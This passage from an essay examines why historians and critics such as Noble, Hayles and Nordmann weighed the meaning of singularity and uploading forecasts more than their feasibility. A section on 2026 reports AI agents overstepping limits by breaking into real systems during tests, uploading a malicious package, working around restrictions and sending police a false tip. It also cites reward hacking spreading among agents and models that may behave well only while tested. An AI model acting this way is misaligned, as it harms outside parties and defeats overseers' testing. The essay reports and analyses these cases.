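Kurzweil's own figures support Lanier's point that software lagged far behind hardware. Kurzweil's better answer was that nobody would have to write out an intelligent program rule by rule, because a short set of instructions can start a process that learns the rest. He estimated that the human genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet a brain with 100 trillion connections grows from it.

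Kurzweil's prediction was closer to what happened, although language models learned from text rather than from the models of brain regions he had recommended. Lanier had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that faster hardware would not be enough without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, a shortage of good programmers will not limit its progress.

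### From eugenics to general AI

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the older critique of interests to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page presenting their paper, Gebru's research institute DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

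"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists look forward to minds spreading through the universe. The Rationalists are an internet community devoted to clear reasoning, and many of them fear AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap so much in their members and ideas that scholars should study them together.

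They trace the bundle to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their account of two waves. The first came in the early twentieth century, when eugenicists tried to control who had children and several countries sterilised people by force. The second came later in the century, when genetic engineering offered parents a way to choose their children's traits. Transhumanism connects the two waves, and this connection is well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

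The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, also says that the eugenicists' prejudices remain, including racism and ableism. Some evidence supports this. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, for example, Nick Bostrom considered whether less intelligent people might have too many children, though he thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant. But this passage does not explain why a programmer in San Francisco works on AGI, just as Noble's quotations did not explain why the army paid for simulators.

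Eugenic origins don't show that a project is dangerous either, since inferring danger from origins would be the genetic fallacy again. To show that AGI carries a eugenic taint, critics have to find something in its design or use that ranks people as the eugenicists did. A hiring program that marks down disabled applicants would be good evidence, and it would be equally bad whether or not its makers had heard of Huxley.

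Gebru and Torres make a separate engineering argument that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays against scans that doctors have already diagnosed, but nobody can draw up a comparable test for a system meant to do anything at all. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with well-defined jobs.

Some researchers who fear a machine takeover have reached a similar view from a different starting point. Writing in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others urged governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A machine that plans far ahead might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to go undetected might itself be dangerous. The two groups disagree about much else, but both hold that some AI systems can't be safely tested. That point matters a great deal in judging the danger, and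 neither group's argument for it depends on the history of eugenics.

The TESCREAL label has drawn more criticism than the engineering. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* calls it a lazy concept that reduces diverse ideas to one conclusion. This objection is strong because some people grouped under the label want to build AGI as fast as possible, while others want governments to forbid it. Knowing that both sides were TESCREALists would do little to help a legislator decide whether to allow a risky experiment.

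Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argues that the common origins of AI's boosters and doomers explain their quarrel. Both expect AGI to transform the world, and Torres thinks this shared belief crowds out other concerns. The argument resembles Brown and Duguid's remark about optimists and pessimists. Torres may be right about how each side came to its views, but that does not show which side is right about the danger.

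Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. They remained more concerned about present problems than about catastrophe.

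This is good evidence about the public, but the critics are often more concerned with funders, journal editors and legislators. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which Gebru and Torres's paper appeared, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their conclusion that shaping the discussion of AI is a form of power. A survey of ordinary readers could not detect these limits on computer scientists. Someone would have to examine which grant proposals failed and which papers were never published.

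The complaint about flattery is probably right about some advertising, but a boast about a machine's power can still be true.

### Becker checks the physics

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, combines the two kinds of criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires and the thinkers they admire believe in salvation through technology. In his account, this belief promises them an escape from death and every other limit, and makes the endless growth of their companies look like a moral duty. Unlike Noble, he also asks whether the promises could come true.

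His case against settling space is very effective. Mars has hardly any air, too much radiation and poisonous salts in its soil. Even after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, Earth would be a better place to live, so Mars would make a poor refuge. This argument doesn't depend on whether the people who want to go there are looking for heaven.

Becker's case against the singularity is weaker. He points out that exponential growth always ends, and that engineers cannot make a transistor smaller than an atom. Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection in 2001, when he told Lanier that each technology levels off but another takes over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. That pattern is not guaranteed to continue, but we cannot tell from Becker's limit how capable machines will be when they reach it. Companies have also kept increasing their computing power by buying more chips.

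Like Kelly, Becker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, and he regards a takeover by superintelligent machines as a fantasy. The doubt about intelligence is reasonable, but it is a poor argument that AI is safe, because a machine with uneven abilities could be dangerous on a computer network even if it were harmless in a kitchen.

### People who welcome their successors

Some people in technology do hold the belief the critics describe, that machines should replace people. Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by reward. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that succession was inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species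 because Musk worried about digital minds replacing people. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, declared in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

Other enthusiasts want to join the machines. Joy quotes Danny Hillis, who said he was as fond of his body as anyone but would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200. When Joy told him his fears, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy thought that people who moved into machines would probably stop being human in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Hayles raised a related problem in her essay for Metanexus. Transhumanists assume that "we" will be citizens of the future they describe, although the singularity is meant to be a complete break with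 everything human.

A historian's questions about motive can matter to safety, even though a few famous examples do not show how common the wish for succession is. Sutton's hopes are not evidence that machines will take over. But if the head of a laboratory shared them, that person would have less reason to stop a risky experiment, and the public would have more reason to want someone else to have the power to stop it.

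### What agents did in 2026

For most of this dispute, nobody had machines that could act for long on their own. By 2026 companies were using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and several companies had published accounts of agents doing things nobody intended.

The most serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that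 their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases on real websites. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described one case in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police didn't learn what had happened for about two months.

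These cases support the first two steps towards succession. Machines now carry out long tasks without supervision, and some do things their makers did not want. Lanier wrote that there was "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", and he could fairly point to the people who had left the tests connected to the internet. But no person chose to upload the malicious package. People can be responsible for a machine's action without having decided on it, just as a dog's owner is responsible when it bites a visitor.

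The cases are weaker evidence that machines have goals of their own. People gave the hacking models their goals, and the models chose harmful ways to reach them. That is enough to cause an accident, but it does not show that a model had its own goal of surviving, gaining power or replacing anyone, as a successor in Moravec's sense eventually would.

Another experiment bears on Brown and Duguid's claim that robots were harmless because they had no social life. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied about 20,000 agents that could cheat at their tasks. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents can therefore pick up bad habits from one another, though they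 are still far from organising themselves as people do.

The record so far is mostly reassuring about whether people can stop such machines. Anthropic found the incidents and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and none of the agents resisted. But the companies discovered some of these actions late, and a more capable agent could do much more in two months than send a false tip.

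Machines also cannot yet do without people. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month the laboratory's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains, so this dependence may be shrinking. But machines still depend on people for physical work, such as mining metals, running chip factories and repairing power stations. Robots cannot yet clean a bathroom, so they will not take over that work soon.

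The drift that Joy found in Kaczynski's passage requires only that people keep preferring the machines' decisions until they can no longer manage without them. It does not require a robot rebellion or machines that reproduce. Reports of agents that broke the rules are poor evidence about this drift, because the agents most likely to cause it are the ones that do their jobs well.

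## Why the critics asked what the vision meant and not whether it would happen

Noble and Hayles, writing in the 1990s, mostly asked where Moravec's vision came from and what it meant. Most of the evidence researchers now have about how AI agents behave, and about how much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring, did not exist yet. But Moravec had already published his estimate of the brain's computing power and his chart of computer prices, and they could have disputed those.

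### How much they left out

This is almost entirely true of Noble, whose chapter on AI seems not to ask whether anyone could copy a brain.

It is less true of Hayles. At the end of *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles wrote that there is a limit to how smoothly people can join with intelligent machines, because the machines have different bodies and did not evolve as humans did. This is a factual claim that might be false. She approached it mainly through the history of cybernetics. People paralysed from the neck down are better evidence on this point than the transcripts of the Macy conferences, whichever view they support. They usually keep their memories, opinions and sense of humour, which suggests that a mind can lose the use of most of its body and remain much the same. A defender of Hayles could reply that their brains still receive hormones and sensations from the face.

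Other critics asked whether the forecasts would come true. Lanier doubted that software would improve enough, Brown and Duguid thought society would slow the technology down, and Becker checked the physics. Noble and Hayles could therefore have discussed feasibility too, and they had some reason for saying so little about it.

### "Someone of Moravec's obvious intelligence"

Hayles began by asking how someone of Moravec's "obvious intelligence" could believe that mind can be separated from body. She thought him too intelligent for foolishness to explain his mistake, so she supposed that something other than good evidence had persuaded him and looked for it in the surrounding culture.

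An uploading enthusiast could ask in return how someone of Hayles's obvious intelligence could believe that a mind needs a human body. The enthusiast might then write a history of literary theory, explaining that scholars had spent years attacking the separation of mind from body and that a young critic who defended it would have been poorly received. That history could be accurate and worth reading, but it would not show that Hayles was mistaken.

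Moravec had also answered Hayles's question in advance by arguing that a person is a pattern. To show that he needed some further motive, a critic would first have to find a premise in that argument that an intelligent reader should have rejected. Hayles did attack the comparison between a person and a message, but she spent far more of the book on how such comparisons became popular. She took the fact that Moravec was "far from alone" as a sign of a cultural pattern, and did not consider that other people might have found the same reasons convincing.

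Hayles explained that she chose history because later users of the idea that information is separate from matter had forgotten that anyone ever objected to it. She looked for moments when researchers had disputed the idea, so that readers would see their increasingly virtual world as the result of particular decisions rather than of an irresistible technology. Readers in 1999 could still reject Shannon's definition of information, as MacKay had in the 1950s.

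This is a good reason to write the history of things people can choose, such as a definition or a research budget, but people can't choose whether a copied brain would be conscious any more than they can choose the boiling point of water.

Hayles probably did not avoid the engineering for lack of technical understanding. She had trained in chemistry and worked through technical articles on information theory, computer simulation and cognitive science. She also discussed artificial life with people who built it, including Thomas Ray, who wrote Tierra, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. She was not a neuroscientist, but she knew when a question was for scientists to settle, writing that "the jury is still out" on whether the universe is a giant computation.

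### Explaining a belief without judging it

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor argued that historians of science should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Scholars call this the symmetry principle. Historians had often explained false beliefs by prejudice or class interest and true ones by the evidence, which Bloor thought unfair to both sides. In the 1820s, many people in Edinburgh believed in phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. A historian who follows Bloor may ask what the phrenologists stood to gain, but must ask the same about the anatomists who opposed them.

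The rule suits forecasts particularly well. Nobody in 1988 knew whether people would ever copy minds, so the truth cannot explain why Moravec expected it or why Searle did not. Geraci, whose work comes closest to applying the rule, argued that people who let these promises guide public debate also accept particular reasons for funding robotics, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

Noble and Hayles fit Bloor's rule badly, and he would have objected to both projects because each begins by deciding which side needs explaining. Hayles looked for a cultural explanation of Moravec's view because she thought he was wrong, and she did not look equally hard for the cultural causes of her own belief in embodiment. Noble, as Stalder summarises him, thought an irrational motive lay at the core of modern technology and that people had to recognise it before they could criticise it.

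Other sociologists study how forecasts affect the people who hear them. In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how a promise can become an obligation. Engineers say a device is possible, a ministry pays for research, rival firms fear falling behind, and soon nobody in the industry can safely ignore it. The promise attracts money and talent before anyone knows whether it is true, and the money may help make it true.

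Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The philosopher Nordmann notes in *If and Then* (2007) that it partly fulfilled itself because the computer industry used it as a road map. Moravec's dates depended on the falling price of computing. If prices fell partly because chip makers planned for them to fall, his chart would become less reliable as soon as those companies lost confidence or ran out of money. A sociologist who asks how people use such a forecast therefore also learns something about whether it will come true.

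Geraci found similar effects for the wider vision. By 2010 *Rolling Stone* had profiled Kurzweil, the Tribeca Film Festival had selected a documentary about him as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions, and supporters had opened a Singularity University in California. A scholar can study these effects without deciding whether the singularity will happen. But most research on technological expectations appeared after Noble and Hayles had finished their books, so it explains later scholars' approach better than theirs.

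### Popular books and a discredited field

The forecasters made it easy to read them as prophets. Moravec put his calculations and his promise of immortality in the same book, and Geraci quotes a passage from *Mind Children* that calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Hayles, a literary scholar trained to notice stories, classed *Mind Children* as popular science and was shocked by its story of the uploading operation, not by its arithmetic about the retina.

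Yet Penrose and Searle also reviewed popular books for a general magazine, and they argued about whether computers could be conscious. A critic who wanted a testable claim could therefore find one in such a book. The genre probably had more influence on which pages Noble and Hayles quoted than on which questions they asked.

AI's poor reputation in the 1990s gave the critics another reason not to ask whether the vision would happen. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people get by in the world through skills they cannot put into rules, so no set of rules would make a machine intelligent. By the time MIT Press reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the disappointment with expert systems seemed to have proved him right. Many readers also thought Searle had shown with his Chinese Room argument that computers could never understand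 anything. A historian might reasonably have concluded that philosophers had already settled the question.

But Dreyfus had not refuted Moravec. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a machine that works without explicit rules. Engineers could then build another machine of that kind. Moravec's surgeon does not need to write down the rules of human skill, because the surgeon imitates the tissue that has the skill. Language models also do without such a list, since they learn from examples. Dreyfus was right about the flaws in the AI of his day, but they gave him less reason for pessimism about later machines than many readers supposed.

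Noble may have thought AI would make no progress, but Hayles expected it to advance. She described programs that learned to sort email by watching which messages their owners kept, and she forecast, quite accurately, that machines would make many decisions nobody noticed. She could believe that computers would become capable, but not that a mind could survive being moved into one.

### Noble's present tense

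Noble began with *America by Design* (1977), a Marxist account of how corporations and their managers took control of scientific knowledge. He then studied automation in *Forces of Production* (1984) and the exclusion of women from science in *A World Without Women* (1992), and published his book on religion in 1997. Stalder describes this as a move from the material forces that shape technology to the cultural ones.

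In *Forces of Production*, Noble compared two ways of automating a machine tool. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, which it then replayed to make more. In numerical control, a programmer in an office calculated the movements and sent them to the workshop on tape. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control, even when it was less reliable, because it took power away from machinists. To make this argument he had to find out how the machines worked and how often they failed, so he was able to assess a technology when his case required it.

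The Los Angeles Times reviewer thought Noble's assessment of numerical control had been premature, because the technology improved faster than he expected. This might have made Noble wary of judging young technologies, but that is only a guess.

Noble's politics are a better-documented reason. His essay series "Present Tense Technology" (1983) complained that people discussed technology in the future tense, with benefits always about to arrive, while workers were already losing their jobs. He wanted those workers to be able to refuse a machine because of what it was doing to them now, without first winning an argument about progress. If he had debated whether machines would match human intellect by 2040, he would have been discussing technology in the future tense too.

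Noble's complaint about unmet human needs at the end of *The Religion of Technology* follows from this, as does his lack of interest in Moravec's predicted dates.

But Noble, as a labour historian, had more reason than most people to ask whether Moravec was right that robots would do everybody's job. If the prediction was false, employers could still use it to frighten workers into accepting lower wages, and a union would want to know that the threat was empty. If it was true, the union would need to secure its members an income before they lost the power to strike. Noble's politics explain why he wanted to ask a different question, but this one still mattered to the people he cared about.

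### The vanishing "if"

Nordmann went further than Noble and gave a principled reason for refusing such debates. He was criticising ethicists who discussed immortality and mind-reading machines as if the technology were already on its way. He noticed that speakers often begin with a bare possibility ("if people could live for ever"), then drop the "if" and end with something that everyone must do at once. It may be true, for example, that withholding immortality would be like murder if somebody had it to give. Nordmann warned that this could become the charge that anyone who doubts immortality research is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

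One of his examples comes from a workshop on devices that let people with paralysis spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 a patient could send a computer 2 bits a minute. Four years later a patient could send 40, or about five letters. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that, if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020.

Two measurements are not enough to fix a rate of progress. A reader could continue the trend in at least two ways:

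- Adding 9.5 bits a minute every year gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020.
- Multiplying by 20 every four years gives about 1.4 million.

Speech at 150 words a minute needs about 6,000 bits a minute, at 8 bits per letter. Patients would have reached that rate by 2013 on the faster trend, but would still be far short of it in 2020 on the slower one. Nordmann was right that the minutes made a guess look like a calculation.

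The guess was not foolish, however. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded 62 words a minute from a woman's attempts to speak, using electrodes in her brain. Nordmann had also doubted that such devices would ever transmit thoughts, since a thought has a meaning and may not be an object in one person's brain. The Stanford device does not resolve this doubt, because it decodes the signals for moving the mouth.

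Another of Nordmann's examples has held up less well. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that ruling out human-level AI by 2050 was a big assumption, which could well be false. Nordmann compared this argument to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. But Bostrom was only asking people to consider a possibility, and after twenty years of progress in AI his advice looks sound.

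Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce and should go to technologies that already exist. His example was deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes that can change a patient's mood as soon as they are switched on. Putting existing technologies first makes sense when two problems are equally serious, but less so when the unlikely one would be far worse, just as people insure their houses against fire even though a fire is unlikely.

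Nordmann still wanted ethicists to judge a technological vision by its likelihood as well as its merit. He praised the public response to global warming because people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. In a footnote, he observed that historians of technology considered Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating progress crudely inaccurate but seemed simply to ignore them, and he said that a public rebuttal would be helpful. Noble and Hayles had mostly left this kind of work undone.

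In the same footnote, Nordmann also took a shortcut by remarking that readers would trust the graphs less if all they knew about Kurzweil was that he believed he had aged only two years in sixteen. Such a strange belief is a reason to check his graphs carefully, but they may still be accurate.

Nordmann did think improbable visions had a proper use. People who are not trying to predict anything can ask what a wish for immortality shows about their lives now. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) similarly argues that speculation can bring up values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Hayles came to use transhumanism this way, and her Metanexus essay called it an "irritant" that provokes more responsible thinking about the future than it produces itself. She cited Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which copied minds find life as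 a program so unbearable that they try to kill themselves within fifteen minutes. The novel assumes that the copying works, which lets readers consider whether anyone should want it.

### A sociologist who made predictions

The symmetry principle did not prevent sociologists from judging machines. Harry Collins, one of the best-known practitioners of Bloor's kind of sociology, had studied physicists' quarrels over gravitational waves without taking sides. Yet in *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued at length about what computers could and could not do.

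Collins's argument grew out of his fieldwork. In the early 1970s he had studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that none succeeded from published instructions alone. They needed contact with somebody who had already built one. He concluded that people pick up much of what they know by belonging to a group, often without being able to state it. A computer belongs to no group, so he expected it to do well only at tasks that people are content to perform the same way every time.

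He also thought people overestimate machines because they correct the machines' mistakes without noticing. For example, a calculator converts a height of 5 feet 9 inches to 175.26 centimetres, and its user rounds the answer because nobody describes a person's height so precisely.

In the 1990s Collins proposed an editing test for machines. A machine would have to correct the errors in a passage while leaving wordplay and other deliberate oddities alone, which a fluent reader does easily. He thought it would need to share in human social life to do this well. Language models now edit such passages routinely. Collins could reply that they have shared in social life indirectly, through the text they learned from, but this is much less contact than he seemed to require. He was probably wrong, and readers can judge this because he said what would count against him.

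### The debate on the Extropian mailing list

In the 1990s, people did debate the singularity on technical grounds, but most of them found the idea attractive. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's essay. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson invited Good, Moravec, Minsky and the economist Hal Varian, among others, but not Hayles or Noble, whose book had come out the previous year.

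Hanson's own comment examined the assumptions behind a runaway. Suppose an engineer takes a year to make herself 1% more productive, then starts on the next 1%. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, each takes her slightly less time than the last, and the total time is finite:

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years

After 101 years, she would have made infinitely many improvements. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each one takes 1% more work than the one before, every step lasts exactly a year and she improves at a steady 1% a year. If each takes 2% more work, she gradually slows down.

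The figures are only an illustration, but Hanson offered evidence that difficulty does rise. Average intelligence test scores had climbed at a steady rate through the twentieth century. For decades, better computers had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law. On the mailing list, Hanson also asked whether the "progress" that Vinge expected to accelerate was something economists could measure, such as growth in world output.

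Alexander Chislenko, another participant, warned that faster hardware alone might produce only "a lot of very fast insects". He also noticed that forecasters tend to plot whatever is about to stop growing, first population, then energy, then space travel, and now computers. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

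Max More, who led the Extropians, compared the singularity to religion himself, writing that it combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He concluded that such an attractive idea needed especially careful examination, then argued that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Noble had made much the same comparison at book length without going on to examine the idea.

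After Hanson objected to Vinge's earlier image of an "opaque wall" across the future, Vinge (1998) made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In his reply to the list, he said that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Hanson complained that participants in the debate kept moving on to their own versions of the singularity, so no single version got enough criticism. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he did not see the problem. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later republished the exchange in *The Transhumanist Reader*, where historians of technology were not especially likely to find it.

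### Neglect in other departments

Other academics besides historians and literary scholars also left the forecasts untested. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that most philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken a great interest in the singularity, though one might expect them to. Even the 1965 article by Good, an eminent statistician, had attracted little attention. Most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Chalmers suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off.

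This makes it harder to explain the silence by anything peculiar to technology studies. AI researchers did not follow Bloor's principle, and few of them had come from labour history. If they too ignored the singularity, a simpler explanation is that it seemed too remote to be worth their time. Even Chalmers, who took the idea seriously, wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

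Some of the resistance was reasonable. After Chalmers gave a talk on the subject in 2009, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers had refused to define "AI", "AI+" and "AI++", the three levels of intelligence in his argument. The published paper does define them. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

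Chalmers later replied to a symposium of 26 contributions on his paper, so academics were evidently willing to argue about the singularity when the argument appeared in a journal with numbered premises. This is weak evidence that the popular form of the earlier books had discouraged such debate, since people who agree to contribute to a symposium are already interested.

### Which reasons mattered most

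The critics stated some of their reasons, and a historian has to infer the rest. The table lists the explanations from most to least supported.

| Explanation | What the critics said | What a historian has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Noble wanted people to judge technology by its present effects, and Hayles wanted readers to contest ideas while they still could | That this is why they passed over the engineering |
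| Credibility | Hayles could not believe that a mind would survive the move to a computer | That Noble also thought the forecasts too unlikely to test |
| Method | Geraci openly set plausibility aside | That Noble and Hayles did so as a matter of method |
| Genre | Hayles classed *Mind Children* as popular science | That she would have treated a technical paper differently |
| Principle | Nordmann objected to speculative ethics in 2007 | That earlier critics already shared his objection |

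Of the five reasons, politics ranks first because Noble had complained about the future tense fourteen years before he published *The Religion of Technology*, so he can't have invented the reason afterwards to excuse an omission. Credibility is a close second and the only one that also explains the neglect in computer science and philosophy. It may rank first for Hayles, because she was sure that Moravec was wrong before she began her research.

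Method explains well why Geraci asked what the vision meant, but not why the two most important authors here did. Genre affected what those two quoted. Principle explains the least, because Nordmann wrote too late to influence either of their books and because he wanted somebody to check the forecasts.

Private papers could change this order. For instance, if Noble told a friend in a letter that uploading was too silly to discuss, credibility would rank above politics as a reason.
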